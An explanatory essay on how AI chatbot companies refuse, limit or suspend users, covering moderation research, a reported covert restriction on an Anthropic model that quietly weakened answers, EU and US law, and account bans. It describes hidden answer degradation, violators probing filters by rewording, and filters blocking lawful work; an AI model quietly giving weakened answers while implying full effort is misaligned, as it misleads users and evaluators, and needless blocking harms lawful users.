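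Zhou and colleagues report that the bots' lead appeared in every category and was larger for harmful content than for formatting, so the mix of categories probably doesn't fully explain it. But the categories are broad. "Harmful or illegal content" covers both copyright infringement and sexual content involving minors, and bots may have handled the easier cases within it.

The researchers suggest that a bot's message feels less like a personal judgement, but they didn't ask users how they felt. Reddit's standard bot also applies conditions that human moderators write, such as a minimum account age. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people will take a simple instruction from a machine, but much weaker evidence that they would accept an AI system's judgement about whether a request for a login-bypass program is honest.

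### What do people think of machine moderators?

Experiments can separate people's views of the moderator from their views of the offence. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about contentious posts. They randomly varied whether the post stayed up and whether the decision was attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants then answered five questions, on subjects such as trust and impartiality, which gave each process a legitimacy score from 5 to 25.

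Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. Algorithms scored 0.8 points lower than contractors, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Half of the participants named the algorithm the most impartial of the four, yet a third named it the least trustworthy. Many said software has no agenda, while others doubted it could understand context.

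Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered far more than who made it. Going from strong disagreement to strong agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, four times the gap between experts and algorithms. Participants were judging strangers' posts, and someone whose own account is at risk may care even more about the result. *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), an article on criminal justice, argues that a system that can pursue only one aim should choose moral credibility over perceived legitimacy. For a chatbot company, that would mean fixing a filter that blocks honest work before improving the message that tells users about the block.

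Larger experiments also find little general hostility to machines. In *Common Sense or Censorship* (2023), João Gonçalves and colleagues tested reactions to deleted comments among nearly 2,900 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants thought algorithmic moderation was more transparent than human moderation, especially when they received no explanation. Referring people to the general guidelines made the outcome seem less fair, which suggests that a link to the rules is a poor substitute for a specific reason.

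People's views also vary with the offence and the penalty. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) reports an experiment with 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter. Participants thought restorative moderation, which tries to repair harm instead of punishing the offender, was fairer for legal content that broke a platform's rules than for illegal content. People may therefore find a chance to change more appropriate for a borderline request than for a crime.

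The evidence on appeals is less encouraging. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several ways of letting people contest an automated decision. Compared with offering no appeal, none of them made the decision seem fairer, made the system seem more accountable or trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision, and some also objected to the use of automation or to moderation in general.

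*AppealMod* (2023) points out an important limitation of this experiment: the cases were hypothetical and no appeal could change the result. By contrast, *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes research by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which people used an algorithm to help divide something among a group. Being able to correct or appeal the result made it seem fairer. Together, the two experiments suggest that people value an appeal when it might succeed, but their tasks were so different that this is only a plausible guess.

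### Can fair treatment win acceptance for unfair decisions?

If an enforcer can win people's acceptance just by being polite, that acceptance is a poor guide to whether it has the right to enforce rules. MacCoun (2005) reviewed three decades of research on procedural justice in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* and warned that people's concern for fair treatment leaves them open to manipulation and exploitation.

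One study MacCoun reviewed followed people in American federal courts who had taken a dispute to arbitration and could accept the award or insist on a trial. Their decisions were more strongly associated with how fair the procedure seemed (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). If the awards were fair, accepting them saved everyone a trial. But the finding also suggests that a court could persuade people to accept too little money by listening to them politely. MacCoun asks whether some satisfaction with fair procedures is "false consciousness", meaning contentment with an arrangement that works against one's interests.

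Being heard can also raise false hopes. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) found in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* that people who have a say in a process come to expect the result they want. A reply box under a suspension notice could create this expectation even if nobody reads the replies.

AI makes the danger greater because courtesy now takes almost no effort. A police officer has to work at being patient with every driver, but a language model can write a considerate message to each of a million suspended users. The company can then test which wording leads to the fewest complaints.

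A defender of notice can reply that notice gives people facts as well as a pleasant experience. Suppose the hobbyist reads, "We suspended your account because you asked for a program to break into a router you do not own." She can see which part is wrong and send a receipt for the router, whereas a message that only thanked her for her patience would give her nothing to dispute.

The difference should be visible in who appeals. In the earlier illustration, 500 lawful users and 940 violators remained flagged after human review. If 20% of each group appealed after receiving a bare notice, there would be 288 appeals, 100 of them from lawful users. A courteous but uninformative message might halve the rate in both groups, leaving 144 appeals, 50 of them from lawful users. A specific explanation might persuade most of the violators that the decision was correct while showing lawful users what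 to challenge. If 5% of violators and 40% of lawful users then appealed, there would be 247 appeals, 200 of them from lawful users.

Both messages reduce the total number of appeals, so a company that counts only appeals could mistake the harmful message for the better one. It could tell them apart by reviewing a random sample of the penalties, including those nobody appealed.

The reply works only for notices that are specific and true. "You broke our rules" is little more useful than an apology, and a false reason could lead an innocent person to argue about the wrong thing. Explanations meant to empower individuals can also leave them dependent on others, as *Beyond transparency* points out. The hobbyist can check a claim about her own router herself, but she would need someone with access to many cases to check whether the filter treats similar users alike.

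## Should an AI model tell users when it refuses or limits its help?

Most users never have an account suspended. They are far more likely to encounter a chatbot's rules when the model declines a request or gives less help than it could. The hobbyist who wants a program to test her router might get a plain refusal, part of what she asked for, an answer from a weaker model, or a deliberately weakened answer that looks like any other. Only the last would leave her unaware that a rule had affected her. In June 2026, Anthropic released its most capable public model to date, with a restriction of this last kind. A day later, it promised to make the restriction visible.

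### Four designs

Each design gives different information to the hobbyist and to someone who wants to break into other people's routers.

| Design | What the user learns | What an innocent user can do next | What a determined violator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The model won't do this task, and perhaps why | Explain her purpose, seek an exemption or go elsewhere | This wording failed |
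| Partial help with the limit stated | What the answer leaves out | Use the safe part and look for the rest | Roughly where the model draws the line |
| Visible transfer to a weaker model | A filter reacted, and the answer may be worse | Use the weaker answer, seek an exemption or go elsewhere | Which requests set off the filter |
| Hidden restriction | Nothing | Puzzle over a poor answer | Nothing from one reply, but something from many |

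An open refusal helps the hobbyist most when it comes with a reason, but models can be unreliable at giving reasons. In May 2024, OpenAI published its first Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It thought an ideal refusal would cite the exact rule without guessing at the user's motives, but it had found that citing a rule could sound preachy or accusatory. Models also invented rules, such as a ban on pictures of fruit with human features. A false reason could lead the hobbyist to change the wrong part of her request, so a model that can't identify the rule should just say that it won't help.

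Partial help suits her case best. The model could explain how to check whether her router runs the flawed software, install the fix and switch off remote access, then say that it has left out a working attack. She would have a safer router and know what was missing. A burglar would also learn what the model withholds, but would still have to get it somewhere else. The model needs to admit the omission because she might otherwise mistake a partial test for a complete one and conclude that her router is safe.

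When an AI system visibly transfers a request to a weaker model, the user still gets an answer, but the quality of ordinary work can fall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the relevant filters, scored 88.0%. The filters sent 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts to the weaker Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task. If those transfers explain the whole gap, they lowered scores on the affected attempts by about 18 percentage points (3.7 / 0.209). Because the transfers are visible, a developer can at least see which attempts were affected.

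### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a 319-page report on the model's abilities and risks. Users could see when its filters sent a request they classed as cybersecurity or biology to another model, Opus 4.8. But the safeguards on requests for help developing frontier language models, the most advanced systems of the kind Anthropic itself sells, "will not be visible to the user", according to a passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Such requests include help with designing AI chips and building the software that spreads a model's training across many machines.

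Fable would answer these requests itself, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three methods as examples. It could change the prompt before the model processed it. It could use a steering vector, which alters the model's internal calculations. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and developers can look for a direction *v* in those numbers that corresponds to some behaviour. They then replace a list *h* with

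*h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets how strongly they push the model in that direction. Anthropic could also retrain a small set of parameters to produce a slightly different model for these requests. None of these methods need leave any sign in the reply. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a further assurance from the original passage, that Claude "will still respond helpfully to user requests".

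Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected share would be much higher within those organisations. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected traffic and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguards would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). If they each sent ten times the average, the figure would be about 3%.

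Anthropic restricted this work because it thought the work might help other developers build dangerous AI systems without matching safeguards, although it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms already banned people from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

Within hours, researchers objected to both the restriction and its secrecy. Goldman (2026) collected their complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a research tool "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought "secret sabotage" would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic,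 worried about medical researchers whose projects involve building AI.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the technology would still advance and power would become more concentrated. This objection would apply equally if Anthropic blocked requests openly. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even if some were commercial, to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable, but that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake.

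Anthropic agreed to disclose the restriction but kept it in place. On 10 June it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, with a reason given to developers who connect through its programming interface. It revised the system card the next day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company also gave a national security reason for keeping the restriction, saying it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. Knowing this reason gives a user more to dispute, because a student in an allied country might pose no such threat but still set off the filter.

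### Was there a good reason to hide it?

Anthropic explained its choice of an invisible safeguard in a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it needs time to make one robust. It said it can target an invisible one more narrowly, which would let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

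Visible restrictions are easier to probe than hidden ones. Suppose one rewording in 20 gets past a filter. With a visible transfer, a violator needs about 20 attempts on average, because every reply shows whether the wording worked. With a hidden restriction, the violator has to judge each wording by the quality of the answers. If weakened answers succeed on 60% of tasks and normal ones on 80%, about 50 tasks per wording would usually be enough to tell the two apart. Finding a wording that works would then take around 1,000 requests instead of 20.

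But a company that can afford to train a frontier model can easily afford 1,000 requests to detect a hidden restriction, and it employs engineers who do this kind of testing professionally. A student with one puzzling answer is much less likely to discover the restriction, so hiding it works best against the people who pose the least danger. Anthropic can also make a visible filter harder to probe by watching for accounts that repeatedly trigger it.

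The argument about false positives is weaker, because it counts mistakes without asking what each one costs. If *w* is the share of lawful requests that a safeguard wrongly limits and *c* the cost of each mistake to the user, the hidden version is better for lawful users only when

*w*ₕ*c*ₕ < *w*ᵥ*c*ᵥ,

where *h* and *v* mark the hidden and visible versions. Someone who sees a transfer might lose $5 worth of time before trying another service. Someone who trusts a weakened answer might spend a day looking for a fault in her own code, at a cost of $500. With those invented figures, the hidden safeguard would have to make fewer than one-hundredth as many mistakes. Anthropic did warn of more false positives after the change, so some lawful users probably paid for the visibility with extra interruptions.

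### Why the system card was not notice

Anthropic disclosed the restriction in the system card, where critics learned of it. That was much better than telling nobody, but general publication is a poor way to inform particular people whom a company can easily reach. The Supreme Court held the same about a bank that relied on a newspaper advertisement. Anthropic was already sending each affected user a reply and could have included a sentence about the restriction.

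Even someone who had read the card would not have known whether the restriction had affected her own request. Suppose that the safeguards weaken 3% of a researcher's requests, and that weakened answers fail 40% of the time and normal ones 20%. When an answer fails, the chance that it is a weakened one is

(0.03 × 0.4) / (0.03 × 0.4 + 0.97 × 0.2) ≈ 6%.

She now has a reason to distrust every failure, although about 94% of them are unrelated to the restriction. With a notice on the affected replies, she would know that the restriction didn't cause the other failures.

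The secrecy also threatened outside evaluation. Independent testers treat a poor answer as evidence of what a model can do. Because Fable's transfers are visible, a tester can report results with and without them, or leave out a test that the filters mostly block. Anthropic published no separate Fable score for a benchmark that involves rebuilding a program from its compiled form, because its cybersecurity filters stop that work. Under the hidden restriction, a tester measuring how well Fable could speed up AI research would have recorded a low score with no way of knowing why.

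Such a score could make the underlying model look safer than it is. Anthropic's staff use the unrestricted version, and thieves could steal it. The company gives some outside evaluators versions with different safeguards, so the problem would mainly affect testers without that access. Academics and journalists often lack it, and readers rely on them for independent checks.

### What the companies ask of their models

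Anthropic instead asks Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. This default comes from the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. Businesses that build apps on Claude can't switch off this default. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining, but it shouldn't give a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise, which Anthropic regards as a form of dishonesty.

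Claude did not necessarily break this rule when Fable gave weakened answers, because the company weakened them from outside. If someone alters a model's calculations, the model may not detect that its answer is worse than usual, so it can't tell the user. A promise about the model's honesty therefore protects users only if the company accepts the same duty for everything it does between receiving a message and sending the reply.

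OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Secretly weakening an answer would conflict with both, because it misleads the user about what the model has done and gives her no reason to try another service.

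The revision probably doesn't change the models' behaviour sharply. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But OpenAI removed much of its detailed style guidance and wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). When a company relies more on its model's judgement, users can predict less from the published text and depend more on what the model tells them when it declines.

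Being honest about why a model declined a request could sometimes embarrass a company. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. That is an understandable reason for a business to turn down a request, but a model that declines for that reason shouldn't tell the hobbyist that her test is dangerous.

### How do users react to different refusals?

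In *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (2024), Joel Wester and colleagues compared four styles of refusal: a brief denial with no reason, a factual explanation, an opinion about the request, and a diversion towards something the model could do. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and rated it less useful and less appropriate. They generally liked being diverted.

*Let Them Down Easy* (2025), by Mingqian Zheng and colleagues, reports a larger experiment in which 480 participants judged 3,840 question-and-answer pairs. The researchers varied the style of the answer and the motive behind the question. Participants' opinions depended heavily on the style and hardly at all on the motive. Partial compliance, meaning general information without details that someone could act on, did best, reducing negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

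Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models rarely gave partial compliance on their own. Six reward models, which score answers during training, tended to score it too low. Developers may therefore be training their models to give refusals that users dislike, even where a more general answer would be safe.

These findings support giving partial help, but they don't necessarily support telling users about the limit. People may be content with a general answer because they haven't noticed what is missing, so a hidden restriction could also be rated well until someone discovered it. Participants were also judging answers in a study, and few would have needed the missing details for their own work. A better experiment would give people a real task, tell only half of them what the answer leaves out, and record how many complete the task correctly.

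OpenAI has trained models to give partial help through a method it calls safe completion, which it introduced with GPT-5 in 2025. Instead of teaching the model to sort requests into those it answers and those it refuses, the company scores the answer itself. In simplified form, the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* how safe, each between 0 and 1. A working attack on the router might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and advice on checking and fixing the router 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The formula contains no separate term for admitting an omission. If the graders who set *h* don't reward candour, the model could learn to leave things out quietly.

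### Why a block does not mean a violation

A refusal can also sound like an accusation. Anthropic's filters block more than its published rule prohibits, so a block does not by itself indicate a violation, as Anthropic states. A block on the hobbyist's lawful test, for example, shows only that the filter detected the subject.

The words "by itself" still allow a block to count against her when combined with other evidence, such as a message saying that the router belongs to a neighbour. The sentence also leaves unclear what repeated blocks would mean for her account.

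That matters when she decides what to do next. She would naturally reword the request, perhaps explaining that she owns the router. But Anthropic also forbids users from intentionally bypassing its guardrails, and an automated system might not be able to tell an honest clarification from an attempt to trick the filter. A more useful block message would tell her that she hasn't necessarily broken a rule, that she may clarify her request, and that she can apply for an exemption. This would help violators very little, since anyone can already read about the exemption programmes in the policy.

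### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end rare, extreme conversations after attempts to redirect the user had failed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*. The feature was part of the company's research into whether AI systems might have interests that deserve moral consideration, and the company describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. Anthropic told Claude not to end a conversation when someone might be about to harm themselves or another person.

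The attempts at redirection give the user a chance to change. They amount to a specific warning only if Claude also says what will happen next, for example, "If you keep sending messages like this, I will end the chat." Adding that sentence would take almost no effort. Leaving it out does little harm, because the user can start a new chat at once or, according to *Anthropic’s Claude can now end ‘persistently harmful or abusive’ conversations* (2025), edit an earlier message and try again. Someone in the middle of a long coding session could lose more, since a new conversation may lack much of what Claude had learned about the project.

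On 8 October 2026, Anthropic added a rule to its usage policy against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) set 12 November as the new policy's effective date, which gave people 35 days to learn about the rule. Fable's users had no such period before the hidden restriction began. The announcement also explained the rule's limits. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as saying the rule would apply only in extreme cases with "no discernible purpose", and not to common kinds of frustration, dark creative themes or model testing.

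With that explanation, it is fairly clear that the rule covers someone who torments a chatbot for hours for fun, but not someone who swears at it over a broken spreadsheet. Some cases remain doubtful, such as someone who insults Claude every night because it helps them calm down. But as Chief Justice Warren wrote about statutes, a few doubtful cases don't make a rule too vague if it plainly covers a general class of conduct.

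The word "cruel" is still unusually hard to apply to the treatment of Claude. The Supreme Court upheld Rockford's noise ordinance partly because people could judge a disruption by its effect on the school, and people can usually recognise the effects of cruelty on a person or an animal. Nobody knows whether insults have any comparable effect on Claude, so a user has to judge the conduct by its length, tone and apparent purpose. The word "discernible" adds to the uncertainty, because a novelist's or a researcher's purpose may be obvious to them but not clear from the chat.

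The policy states the rule more clearly than the penalty. Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the rule's wording doesn't mention bans, and reports that ending the conversation will remain the main response. But a general clause elsewhere in the policy allows Anthropic to warn anyone it suspects of breaking any of its rules, or to limit, suspend or terminate their access. A user who reads only the policy can't tell whether they would lose a chat or their account for being cruel to Claude.

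Many users also had little reason to look for rules about how they may speak to software, because people don't normally expect such rules to exist. Lambert similarly had no reason to ask whether she needed to register with the Los Angeles police. A blog post and some press coverage would reach only part of Claude's audience. Redirection helps because it reaches users while they can still stop. Anthropic could also help by copying the exclusions from its announcement into the policy, as it already does for authorised security research, and by adding there that it will normally respond by ending the chat.

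## Should an account holder be warned before suspension, and who gets a warning now?

A suspension harms a user more than a refusal does. When a chatbot declines the hobbyist's request, she can ask for something else, but if the company suspends her account, she loses access to the service and perhaps to the work she keeps there. Suspensions also tend to follow several flagged requests, so the company usually has time to warn her first, though very few laws require it to.

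### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the EU's main law on how online services treat what their users write and share. Its lightest duties apply to every service that carries or stores other people's information. It adds duties for hosting services, which store information at a user's request, and still more for online platforms, which also spread that information to the public.

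Under Article 17, a hosting service must send the user a statement of reasons when it suspends an account, removes a post or makes a post harder to find because of illegal or rule-breaking content. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term at issue and the ways to challenge the decision, and must disclose whether software found the content or took part in the decision. The hobbyist would learn far more from this than from the single word "cyber". But the statement is due only when the restriction begins, so a company can suspend her account without warning her first.

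Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about a suspension, free of charge. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the complaints process, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Software can still make the original decision and sort the complaints. The Act doesn't specify how closely a person must review each complaint, so a reviewer who approved hundreds of software recommendations an hour might comply without helping users.

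A user who loses the complaint can take it to an independent dispute body. This is free or costs a nominal amount, and the user can still go to court, according to *How can I dispute a platform decision?*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The platform doesn't have to accept the body's decision.

Only Article 23 requires a warning before a suspension. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, it requires online platforms to warn people who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content" and then suspend them for a reasonable time. Platforms must weigh how much illegal content the person posted, what share of their posts it made up, how serious it was and, where possible, what they intended.

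Article 23 exists mainly to make platforms suspend people, and it requires a warning first. Someone who advertises counterfeit handbags in dozens of posts must therefore be warned, but the article gives no such right to someone whose lawful posts break a platform's own rules. Those cases fall under the Act's more general duty in Article 14 to enforce company rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. A court could conceivably decide that a permanent ban without warning for a trivial breach was disproportionate, but that possibility gives users much less certainty than a rule requiring a warning.

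### Which of these duties reach a chatbot?

Articles 20 and 23 probably don't cover private conversations with a chatbot, because these don't spread anything to the public. They fit better when a user publishes a conversation as a link that anyone can open. OpenAI has reported disabling shared links, removing customised chatbots from its store and blocking individual search results. It publishes its European reports partly under a provision for online platforms, which suggests it accepts that some of its services are online platforms. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) similarly states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act.

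Article 17 may reach further. A chatbot company stores the hobbyist's conversations and files so that she can return to them, which looks like hosting. If it is, the company must give her a statement of reasons when it suspends her for something she typed, even though nobody else saw it. The company could argue that its main business is generating answers and that storage is incidental.

Even on the broad reading, Article 17 would probably not cover a fallback to a weaker model. The article applies when a service restricts someone because their content is illegal or breaks the terms, and Anthropic's position is that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation. That position avoids accusing the user, but it may also relieve Anthropic of a duty to explain.

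On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which put it in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. The category covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for the classification, reported that ChatGPT's search feature already had 120.4 million monthly users in October 2025. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September 2026.

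The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported that the decision brought tougher duties, such as removing illegal content. The top tier adds duties such as assessing risks to society and paying for independent audits. The decision does little for someone who fears losing her account, because the duties to handle complaints and give warnings apply to online platforms, and a search engine isn't one. Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission classed as very large platforms on the same day, owe their users both.

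The designation could still help account holders indirectly, because the Act requires very large services to assess risks to freedom of expression. An auditor might ask how many people ChatGPT's systems wrongly suspend. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many open questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the company over the coming months.

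Article 12 requires every service the Act covers, including search engines, to give users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's contact point for EU users is an AI chat, and the company also lists a telephone number. That is enough only if a person answers the phone or can take over the chat.

These boundaries lead to an odd result at Anthropic, which firmly promises a warning to somebody who keeps posting obviously illegal material but not to the hobbyist whose lawful requests set off a filter. In *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, the company reserves the right to suspend people who frequently provide manifestly illegal content and adds, "We will provide a warning before suspension." The wording closely follows Article 23.

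The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may do more for some users, since it applies whether or not a service counts as a platform. Its Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this article to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud, because it saw little sign that Uber's staff had done more than approve the software's conclusion. A programmer who earns a living with a chatbot could make a similar argument, but the hobbyist would find it harder because a week without her weekend project probably isn't significant enough.

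### Workers in Seattle and posters in Florida

Seattle has gone much further than the EU in requiring warnings, but only for people who find work through apps, such as food couriers. Since January 2025, its deactivation ordinance has required companies to give a worker 14 days' notice before cutting off access, except in cases of egregious misconduct. The notice must explain the reason, and the worker can see the records it is based on. If the worker challenges the decision, the company has 14 days to reply, and a person with the power to reinstate the worker must certify the reply. The penalty must also be proportionate to the offence.

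Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart sued, arguing among other things that Seattle's ordinance violated their freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to block it in December 2024, reasoning that it regulates the companies' conduct, not their speech. In October 2024, the EU adopted a comparable law for platform workers, which member states had to put into effect by 2 December 2026. It requires that a person make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and that the worker get a written explanation by the day the decision takes effect. Unlike Seattle's ordinance, it doesn't set a general period of advance notice.

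A 2021 Florida law tried to give similar protection to everyone who posts on large social media platforms. It barred the platforms from removing or hiding a post without telling the user. The platform had seven days to send a written notice that gave a "thorough rationale" and explained how it had found the post, including any algorithms involved. Users who received no notice could claim up to $100,000.

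NetChoice, a trade association, challenged the law under the First Amendment. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that the notice rule was probably unconstitutional. American courts let a state require businesses to disclose plain facts, but not when the burden is heavy enough to discourage speech. The judges noted that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter, and thought a platform facing so many potential claims would hesitate to moderate at all. They left most of the law's other disclosure rules in place, including one that gave banned users 60 days to retrieve their data.

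In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back because the lower courts had not considered everything the law might apply to. The justices left open whether Florida could require individual explanations, and told the lower courts to ask whether the required disclosures would unduly burden the platforms' expression.

The appeals court's worry about volume is reasonable for comments but much weaker for accounts. Spending one minute explaining each of a billion removals would take about 17 million hours, or about 33,000 full-time staff for three months. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Spending one minute on each would take 190,000 hours, or about 190 full-time staff for six months. Since software can draft most notices, the actual workload would be smaller. A legislature that wanted to help the hobbyist would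 therefore have a better chance in court with a rule about suspensions than with one covering every blocked message.

### What the chatbot companies promise

OpenAI comes closest to setting out a sequence of steps. It warns users that their activity may conflict with its policies without suspending them, so they can adjust what they do by any deadline in the notice. For some violations, it may close the account if the problem continues or isn't fixed in time. Users can also ask for a review of the warning, which would help the hobbyist because she could explain that the router is hers while her account was still open. She would have good reason to do so promptly, since OpenAI may treat later violations more severely after a warning.

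Because OpenAI says "some" without listing which violations earn a warning, users can't tell in advance whether they will get one. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* offers a little more guidance. It describes warning the user or blocking the reply as the typical response, and a ban for "egregious behavior" as reserved for a very limited set of circumstances.

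People in Europe have somewhat firmer terms. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the company may restrict or close an account only if it determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that one of several grounds applies. It will make reasonable efforts to give notice before terminating an account, so that the user can export her data, unless notice wouldn't be appropriate, continued access might cause damage or the law forbids giving notice. The first exception could cover almost anything. OpenAI also tells British users in the terms that they may be able to sue for breach of contract if it acts against their accounts in a way the terms don't allow. A British hobbyist suspended for work that the published rules permit could try to bring such a claim.

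Anthropic keeps more discretion than OpenAI does under its European terms, which require a reasonable determination. Anthropic can act if it suspects that someone may have violated its policy, and it "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. It doesn't commit to trying the milder steps first. On its help page, Anthropic describes warning users when it believes their prompts violate the policy, and gives repeated violations as a reason for a ban. This suggests that it often warns people before banning them, though it doesn't promise to.

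Anthropic bases its warnings to software developers on the amount of violating activity across the whole account, so a developer may receive one because of what customers typed. The warning is useful only if the developer can find out which customers those were.

Anthropic does better at limiting the damage of a ban. Banned users on its individual plans can still log in to export their data, although Anthropic may restrict what they can export depending on the violation. For someone with two years of notes in her account, being able to export them could matter more than a few days' notice. When Anthropic puts an organisation on hold, members whose own accounts are in good standing can see which organisation is affected and request a review.

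Google made its clearest commitment on 30 November 2026, after an embarrassing weekend. It said that when people break the rules for its Gemini chatbot or its Antigravity coding tool, its standard approach is to warn them first and disable only that service. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, explains that developers cared so much about the limit to one service because people banned from a rival's coding tool lose only that tool, while people who lose a Google account can also lose their email, photos and the means to reset passwords elsewhere.

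A day later, *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Google had put part of this commitment into Antigravity's terms. Under the new clause, users have "an appeal path for re-enablement", and a suspension won't affect their wider Google account. The clause doesn't mention a warning. Google has still only described warnings as its standard approach, which it could change without rewriting its terms.

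### What went wrong in 2026

The developers had some reason to be suspicious. Earlier in the year, Google had suspended people who connected Antigravity to outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini* describes customers paying up to $250 a month who said they had stayed within their quotas and received no clear warning. Google explained that these tools used its systems much more heavily than expected.

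A warning would have suited that problem well. The users weren't hiding anything, most could have disconnected the tool in a minute, and the harm to Google was extra load on its computers. After complaints, a reply in the developer forum thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?* announced an automatic unban for everyone affected. Google's head of Antigravity later acknowledged feedback that the terms had been confusing, and the December version explicitly allows several ways of using the tool through other software. Like General Electric, some of these customers seem to have been penalized under a reading of the rules that nobody had clearly given them.

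In the November case, by contrast, a developer who posts as Noah received notice that Google had disabled his account. According to *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026), the notice said that someone appeared to have used this account and several others to violate Google's policies, and that a bot might have created the account. It also gave a date in October 2027 after which Google would consider deleting the account. Noah had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity at the time. Millions of people saw his post about the ban.

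Noah had his account back within a day. Google said its automated defences against hijacking had suspended it by mistake, and that the suspension was unrelated to his use of AI. Noah said that activating a trial after leaving the account idle for a long time had looked like fraud. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed that security signals caused the lockout.

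The notice was fairly specific, but it was wrong. It named a kind of misconduct but, as far as Faisal reports, didn't identify the other accounts or the rule, so Noah had little to disprove. Google's new commitment on Gemini and Antigravity wouldn't have helped him either, because it covers people who break the rules for those products, and he hadn't broken any. Advance warning is also a poor remedy for this kind of mistake, because if a thief really had taken over the account, the warning might have reached the thief. A wrongly locked-out owner needs a fast way to prove who they are, and Google is expanding verification by text message for that purpose.

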